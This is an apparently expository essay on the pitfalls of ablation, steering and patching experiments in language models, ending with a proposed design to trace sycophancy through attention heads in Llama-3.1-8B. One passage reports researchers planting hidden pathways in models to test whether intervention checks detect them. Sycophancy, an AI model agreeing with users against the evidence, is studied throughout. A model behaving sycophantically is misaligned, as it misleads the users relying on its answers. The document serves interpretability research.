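Researchers often rule out general damage by showing that ablating random neurons has no effect. An ablation can pass this test and still have nothing to do with the content of a question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero narrowed the logit gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero barely changed it. The effect also held on new questions.

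But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relied on this steady signal, and setting it to zero moved the neurons far outside their normal range. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

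An unusual activation can also switch on a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Suppose a neuron outputs x − 5 when x is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and x stays between 0 and 4 on ordinary text. If steering raises x to 8, the neuron outputs 3 and may change the model's answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a worked example in which adding a difference of means flips a decision this way.

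Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four models, made sure the pathways were silent on every test prompt, and ran 1.4 million interventions. The distance from an edited activation to its nearest normal neighbours did not reveal which edits had succeeded through a planted pathway. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", those edits were if anything closer to their normal neighbours than the other successful edits were.

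Their results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, one kind of trained edit relied on such neurons in about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement. The check is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

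### Similar effects by different routes

Near the end of a model, an edit can change an answer's wording without changing the concept behind it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) show this for maths reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained one steering vector at a time to raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with layers 0 to 27. Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six benchmarks with sampled answers. With a vector at any one of layers 0 to 22, it scored between 35.1% and 40.1%, compared with 43.8% after ordinary training of the whole model.

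Steering at different layers in this nearly flat stretch seems to work through different mechanisms. When Sinii and colleagues steered at one layer and followed the change through the model, it became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers, so an early vector did not simply turn into a later one. The effects still partly converged, since steering at any layer except the last shifted the final residual stream in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

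The last layer's vector worked differently, raising the average to 29.4% mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to each prompt produced about three quarters of the same gain. In a study of sycophancy, an edit in the last layers might similarly make an opening such as "You're right" less likely. The rest of the reply would then follow from the new opening, even though the edit did not change how the model assessed the user's claim.

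The profile also had a deep dip at layers 23 and 24, where scores fell to about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to how the vectors passed through the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. Someone looking for processing stages could easily mistake it for a boundary between two stages.

### A concept written at layer 2 and read at layer 6

Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can have a large effect at a layer that neither writes nor reads that concept. In an eight-layer model, for example, layer 2 might write a concept into the residual stream and layer 6 might read it and produce the behaviour, while layers 3, 4 and 5 don't use it.

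| Where the edit is made | Removing the concept direction | Adding it to a prompt without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | No effect | Behaviour appears |
| After layer 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour appears |
| After layer 6 or 7 | No effect | No effect |

Removing the direction at any of four depths abolishes the behaviour, although layers 3 to 5 do nothing with the concept. Steering also works at those depths, but this agreement is not independent confirmation, because both methods depend on whatever is in the stream at layer 4 still being there when layer 6 reads it. Steering even works after layer 1, before the model has computed the concept. Deleting whole layers from the same model would affect the behaviour only at layers 2 and 6.

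In this example, the edges of the plateau show where the model writes and reads the concept. The edges are harder to interpret when more than one layer writes it. Suppose layers 2 and 4 each write half of the signal, and the behaviour is proportional to the total. Removing the direction after layer 2 or 3 halves the behaviour, because layer 4 still adds its half. Removing it after layer 4 or 5 abolishes the behaviour. The effect of ablation is therefore as large after layer 5 as after layer 4, even though layer 5 does nothing.

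Long plateaus in real models may have the same explanation. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer Qwen3-30B selectively at more than half its layers. A signal that stays in the residual stream could produce such a plateau even if most of those layers don't use it.

### The layers left to carry an edit

Later layers can also make an edit larger or smaller. If each later layer multiplies the component along a direction by 1.2, an edit made with ten layers left grows to 6.2 times its original size, while one made with two layers left grows to 1.44 times. If each layer multiplies the component by 0.9 instead, the two edits shrink to 0.35 and 0.81 of their original size. The layer profile falls with depth in the first case and rises in the second, although within each case every layer applies the same multiplier. Self-repair, in which later layers counteract a removal, has a similar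 effect.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, found that a more elaborate version of this calculation could predict whole profiles. They added a small amount of a concept direction at each layer of GPT-2-large and measured how much the concept's score changed at the end of the model. To predict this change, they approximated each layer with a linear map on 32 dimensions and multiplied the maps for the layers after the edit. On tasks including toxicity, irony and sentiment, the predicted and measured profiles had rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00. Some profiles rose steadily towards the end, some had a broad plateau, and others were irregular.

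This shows that a profile's height at layer 20 reflects how all the later layers transform an edit, as well as anything special about layer 20. The computation could still happen in stages, because a sequence of different linear maps could describe a staged computation. The close fit applies to small edits and to a score inside the model, not to behaviour. It was also weaker in the smallest GPT-2, where the average rank correlation was 0.77.

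Some findings are hard to explain by a signal that only persists or grows across layers of the residual stream. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, early heads carried a reference to the user's option, while later heads carried an answer. This is good evidence that different layers do different work, but they could still do it in parallel.

### Chains and votes

Suppose layers 1, 2 and 3 all contribute to a behaviour. In a chain, layer 2 needs layer 1's output, and layer 3 needs layer 2's output to produce the behaviour. In a vote, each layer independently adds 1/3 to a total, and the behaviour occurs only if the total reaches 1.

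| Intervention | Chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour occurs | Total is 1, so behaviour occurs |
| Delete layer 1 | Layers 2 and 3 lack their input, so no behaviour | Total is 2/3, so no behaviour |
| Delete layer 2 | Layer 3 lacks its input, so no behaviour | Total is 2/3, so no behaviour |
| Delete layer 3 | No behaviour | Total is 2/3, so no behaviour |
| Delete layer 1, then restore layer 2's normal output | Behaviour returns | Total is still 2/3, so no behaviour |

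Ablating one layer at a time gives the same flat profile in both models, but later layers depend on earlier ones only in the chain. If we delete layer 1 and then restore layer 2's original output, the chain works again because layer 3 depends only on that output. The same restoration has no effect on the vote because deleting layer 1 does not change layer 2's output.

Layers that add up their contributions have the same ablation profile as layers that work in sequence only when the behaviour needs every contribution. If three layers each contributed 1/3 and the behaviour needed a total of only 2/3, deleting any one of them would have no effect, so none of the three would seem to matter.

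*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes similar cases as logic gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. Researchers can corrupt one input in a normal run (noising) or repair one input in a corrupted run (denoising). Noising one input disables only the AND gate, and denoising one input restores only the OR gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. They prove that noising and denoising can both find all the inputs of ADDER gates, but only noising can do so for AND gates and only denoising for OR gates. A study that only ablates components will therefore tend to miss parallel backups. The type of gate also doesn't show whether the inputs form a sequence, since the two inputs of an AND gate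 could come from layers 5 and 20 and be unrelated.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching of whole components gives the same result for two other mechanisms. In the first, an early component affects the output only through a later one. In the second, the early component affects the output directly, while the later one reads the early component's signal and strengthens or weakens it. A strong effect at the later component could then reflect an adjustment to the signal's size, not a separate stage of processing.

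Components can also share a task unevenly. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked the attention connections through which a model read a name in its prompt. Blocking them in layer 16 alone reduced how often the model relied on the name by 41.2 percentage points, and blocking them in layer 13, 17 or 20 alone reduced it by at least five. Blocking four neighbouring layers together had a larger effect than blocking any single layer, so the paper concludes that several layers read the name redundantly. A profile made by blocking one layer at a time would show a peak at layer 16 and understate the contribution of its neighbours.

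### Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Restoring an output separates the chain from the vote, but some explanations give the same results on every test that researchers normally require. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

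They found 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm. So even perfect results on these tests did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

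When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is some reason to hope that language models allow fewer interpretations, because they have to do many things with the same weights. But they are also vastly larger, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale should show why.

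Yavuz found a milder form of it in three pretrained models with one to two billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone often made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". This worked for 28 of the questions across the three models. In 17 of them, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping groups, each of which was enough to produce the effect by itself. Yavuz inferred this from logits and did not check what the models would write. Separate groups were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

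Different circuits for the same task may be partial samples of one computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices of analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so different circuits do not always reflect the same computation.

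Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model may not care whether an edit at layer 15 interrupts a sequence of steps or removes one of several parallel contributions, as long as it works in new conversations. This is a reasonable defence of the edit, but it does not support the claim that the model processes sycophancy hierarchically, because that claim is about the mechanism.

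Ablation could support an order of processing without identifying the circuit, because claims about layers are much coarser than claims about neurons. Two possible circuits might share no neurons, yet both might have Llama-3.1-8B register a user's opinion by layer 12 and retrieve an answer from layer 17 onward. If this were true of every circuit that fits the evidence, the order would be well supported. It still wouldn't show that the later layer uses the earlier one's result, because the same layers could be involved in the same order if each contributed to the output independently.

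## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Applying the same edit at different layers, one at a time, is not enough to show that a later layer uses an earlier layer's result. Better experiments add a second task, a second edit or a change in timing.

### Double dissociation

If ablating layer 12 makes a model worse at task X but not task Y, and ablating layer 20 does the reverse, neuropsychologists would call the result a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955 to address a weakness in studies of brain damage. Damage to the temporal lobes impaired people's ability to tell things apart by sight. If touch survived the same damage, sight might just be more fragile, which Teuber called "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". A second lesion that impaired touch but not sight would count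 against that explanation.

Teuber was responding to Karl Lashley, whose principle of mass action held that for some abilities the amount of damage matters more than its location. Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost a brightness discrimination habit only after injury to one visual area, but lost a maze habit after destruction of that area or any other of equal size. Lesions covering more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while a simpler one survived lesions of up to 50%. Similarly, a language model that loses any two layers might fail at hard problems but still answer easy ones, so experiments should compare ablations of equal size on tasks of similar difficulty.

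Unequal damage can even imitate a double dissociation. Suppose a model scores as follows after each ablation:

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 ablated | 95% | 70% |
| Layer 20 ablated | 20% | 40% |

The model does better on X than on Y after layer 12 is ablated, and better on Y than on X after layer 20 is ablated. But one system could produce all four scores if ablating layer 20 is more damaging, and if performance on X holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply while performance on Y declines steadily. Davies describes a stricter criterion from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, which compares the two ablations on each task. The model must do better on X after ablating layer 12 than after ablating layer 20, and the reverse must hold for Y. This result doesn't meet the criterion, because the model does worse on Y after ablating layer 20.

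Meeting the stricter criterion still does not prove that the tasks use separate modules. In 1995, David Plaut demonstrated a double dissociation in a neural network that read words by way of their meaning and had no separate modules. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the network could make better use of its recurrent connections when reading them and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, although the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

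Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett attribute those in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage such a network enough times, some results will look selective. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, so a researcher who searches all of them should confirm the best pair on new data.

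Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether it could still start three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that happen to matter for one game, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation. For a language model, that means using tasks that differ as little as possible, such as the same question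 with and without a user's opinion.

A double dissociation between two layers is therefore good evidence that they contribute differently to two tasks. It does not show that one layer uses the other's output, and sometimes it is evidence against that. In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient known as HM had normal short-term memory but could not form new long-term memories, which was consistent with the model. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. This should have been impossible if short-term memory were the only route.

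The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, where a chain would mean that a model has to register a user's opinion before it can agree with it. Any ablation that stops the model registering the opinion should then also stop the agreement, but another ablation could stop the agreement while the model still registers the opinion.

### Blocking one path at a time

A more direct test of a chain is to ablate the early layer and restore the later layer's normal output. This recovers the behaviour if the layers form a chain, but not if they act as a vote. Recovery shows that the damage passes through the later layer, but not how it reaches that layer.

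Path patching can test a particular route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f_0 and f_1, that add their outputs to a running total. Written out in full, the network's output is

G = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1(x_2 + f_0(x_3)).

All four x's are normally the same input, and each marks the start of one path to the output. The researcher can test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output by replacing only x_3, for example with a prompt containing a different opinion. If the final output stays the same, that path does not matter for these prompts. Ablating f_0 would affect the paths from x_1 and x_3 together, so it would not separate the first layer's direct effect from its effect through the second layer.

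Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score an explanation by giving a different input to every path that it calls unimportant:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output) / (average change when every path gets the different input).

One such experiment tested induction, a well-known two-step mechanism that lets a model continue repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". In the simplest account, an attention head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the earlier "N". In a small two-layer model, these paths explained only 28.2% of what the second-layer heads contributed. Letting those heads use more of the first layer's information about the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%. A two-step mechanism can therefore be real even if it leaves much of what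 the heads do unexplained.

Path patching shows which connections matter on a chosen dataset, but not what they compute. It also becomes unwieldy in large models, where researchers have to group paths together because the number of paths at least doubles with every layer. A test of the direct path from layer 12 to layer 20 would miss a signal that passes through layer 15.

### Moving a later activation to an earlier layer

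If a model works in steps, it may run out of layers before it finishes. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this on six Llama and Pythia models with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon and then retrieve Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

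To find out when each name appeared, they copied activations into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the activations represented. When the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the first name became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the second at layer 13.5. On questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts, the names appeared later, at layers 11.9 and 17.2. These averages include only the cases where the method found the name, which was 46% of cases for the first name.

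Biran and colleagues then reran each failed question and replaced a token's activation at an early layer with its activation from a later layer. This method, called back-patching, gives the model more layers in which to finish. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers across the six models. At the last token, it worked best when they moved activations from upper layers to lower ones. They conclude that later layers sometimes lack knowledge that earlier layers have and that the model needs for the second step.

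The criterion for success is lenient, because a question counts as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 combinations. To judge how much the patch's content matters, we would need to know how many questions the same number of unrelated patches would correct.

Back-patching also does not distinguish a chain from iterative refinement, because a model that makes similar small improvements at every layer would benefit from extra layers too. The order in which the two names appear is better evidence for a chain. Replacing Lennon with another performer and seeing the answer change to that performer's spouse would be stronger evidence still. Gurnee and colleagues used this design when they swapped intermediate concepts in Claude.

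### Ablating layers in pairs

The effect of removing one component can depend on which others are intact. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) give an example from neurology in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, but further damage to a deeper structure on the other side can partly restore it. They argue that, strictly, finding out what each region contributes requires testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

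Testing pairs is a practical start. If Δ is how far an ablation lowers the logit of the answer, then

interaction of layers a and b = Δ_ab − (Δ_a + Δ_b).

Suppose the two layers together account for 3 units of the logit:

| Mechanism | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Chain that needs both layers | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
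| Either layer is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| One signal, removed at two depths | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Pairwise ablation distinguishes layers that form a chain from layers whose effects simply add, and it reveals backups that single ablations miss. But it cannot distinguish a chain from a single signal that persists in the residual stream. The outcome also has to be measured as a logit, because if it is measured as the rate of a behaviour, layers whose effects simply add can look like a chain, as in the earlier example of a vote.

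Zavaglia and colleagues summarise such data with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average amount a component adds when components are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. They used it to study eight regions on each side of the brain in stroke patients. Eight regions can be intact or damaged in 256 combinations, but the patient data covered fewer than 80 for each side, so they used a statistical model to predict the rest. Researchers can ablate any combination of layers in a language model, but 32 layers have over four billion combinations, so they would have to test a sample.

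The Shapley value is useful for ranking layers but not for identifying a chain. In the first three rows of the table, it gives each layer the same score, 1.5. The three mechanisms differ in how their layers interact, and averaging removes that difference.

### Unrelated donors and wrong layers

All these designs need controls to check whether almost any edit would have had the same effect. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used several good ones. They trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and patched a 28-layer Qwen model on 100 pairs of boards. The boards in each pair differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activation at the answer position with the activation from the other.

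| Condition | Pairs in which the donor board's best move appeared |
|---|---|
| No patch | 10 of 100 |
| Patch at layer 25 | 66 of 100 |
| Patch at layer 25 from an unrelated board | 12 of 100 |

Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged, which shows that tampering at the answer position is not enough by itself to redirect the move. The unpatched rate shows how often the model makes the relevant move by mistake. Patching from an unrelated donor tests whether the particular board matters.

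Nagar and Tan conclude that the late layers turn the board into a move. They have strong evidence that the activation at layer 25 affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the choice is made there. They patched only the answer position, so earlier layers could have computed the move at other tokens and passed it on after layer 21. The unrelated-donor result is also puzzling, because if layer 25 already held a finished move, a patch from any board should usually transfer that board's move. Perhaps later layers still compare the patched activation with the board in the prompt, in which case the decision is not complete at layer 25.

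### What to compare a removed direction with

Removing a random direction is a common control for directional ablation, but it can be too weak. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A concept direction may carry far more, so removing it takes away more of the activation, regardless of what the direction represents.

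Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, compared their ablation with progressively harder controls. They asked models to find paths through small tree diagrams, and fitted a six-dimensional subspace that encoded each node's depth and its distance from other nodes. Here "hierarchy" refers to the tree in the problem, not to stages of processing in the model. They then removed one of the following at a chosen layer:

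- the fitted subspace
- a random subspace with the same number of dimensions
- the six directions along which activations varied most in the model's reasoning text
- the six directions along which activations varied most at the tokens naming the nodes
- the whole activation

In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing the fitted subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the main directions in the reasoning text. The damage was therefore not specific to the tree structure, though the fitted subspace clearly mattered.

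On school maths problems, removing the distance part of the subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for removing a random subspace. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model's computation is more fragile, not more hierarchical.

A third benchmark shows how overall accuracy can hide an effect. On questions about common ancestors in a tree, the model kept only 52% of its correct answers after the ablation, compared with 73% after a random ablation. But the ablation also corrected about a third of the wrong answers, so accuracy stayed at 40.24%. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best layer without testing it on separate data.

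An ablation can pass a comparison with random edits even when it breaks the whole model. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing one type of MLP weight from the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B reduced its replies to punctuation, while removing weights at random to the same extent did not shorten them. The targeted weights mattered more than random ones, but a model that writes only punctuation has lost every verbal behaviour. Controls should therefore include unrelated tasks as well as random edits.

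As another control, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removes weights proportionally from all layers, so that damage to one critical layer cannot explain the results. This helps show what a set of weights does, but gives no information about depth.

### A worked design for sycophancy

Chen and colleagues identified opinion heads before layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and answer retrieval heads from layer 17 on, so their experiments are a good starting point. A follow-up could use multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, with A, when the user gives no opinion. In one version of each prompt the user suggests B, and in another, C. The outcome is the logit of B minus the logit of A. The researchers would choose the heads using half of the questions and run the tests on the other half.

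Three accounts could explain why the model prefers B when the user suggests it:

- **Chain of stages:** the early heads write a reference to the user's option, and the late heads use it to retrieve B.
- **Parallel vote:** the early and late heads each read the opinion from the prompt, and each separately raises the logit of B.
- **Single persisting signal:** the early heads write a signal for B that stays in the stream until the output, and the late heads add nothing important.

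| Intervention | Chain of stages | Parallel vote | Single persisting signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the early heads their output from the run without an opinion | Preference for B disappears | Preference falls by the early heads' share | Preference disappears |
| Do the same to the late heads | Preference disappears | Preference falls by the late heads' share | Little change |
| Do both | Same effect as either alone | Sum of the two effects | Same effect as changing the early heads |
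| Change the early heads, but hold the late heads at their normal output | Preference returns | Early heads' share stays lost | Preference does not return |
| Change only what the late heads receive from the early heads, from B to C | Model switches to C | No change | Little change |
| Subtract the early heads' output from the stream after the late heads have run | No effect | Early heads' share is lost | Preference disappears |

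The first intervention is close to an ordinary ablation and cannot distinguish a chain from a persisting signal. The fourth and fifth test whether the late heads use what the early heads wrote. The fifth is especially informative because damaging the model would not make it choose C in particular.

The late heads also retrieve answers to ordinary questions, so setting them to zero could damage the model's knowledge. Replacing their output with that from the run without an opinion avoids this. As controls, the researchers would make the same changes to equal numbers of random heads in the same layers, and would try replacement outputs from unrelated questions. They would also ask the model which option the user suggested. If an edit left the model unable to name that option but still inclined to agree with it, the opinion would have to be influencing the answer in another way.

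Back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, could also test timing. Some users express an opinion so indirectly that the model may not represent it until after the first of the late heads. If agreement depends on a chain in which the late heads use that representation, copying it into an earlier layer should make the model more sycophantic. The increase should be larger than the one from copying an unrelated prompt's activation between the same layers.

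Real results would probably fall between the columns. Suppose changing the early heads lowers the preference for B by 3 units, and holding the late heads at their normal output restores 2.4 of those units. Then 80% of the early heads' effect passes through the late heads, and the rest takes other routes. Self-repair could make the initial drop understate the early heads' effect, so the researchers should also record each head's direct effect and repeat the edits at several strengths.

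Researchers would have to select the heads again for other forms of sycophancy, because Chen and colleagues found that many of the early heads changed when the user only asked "Are you sure?"
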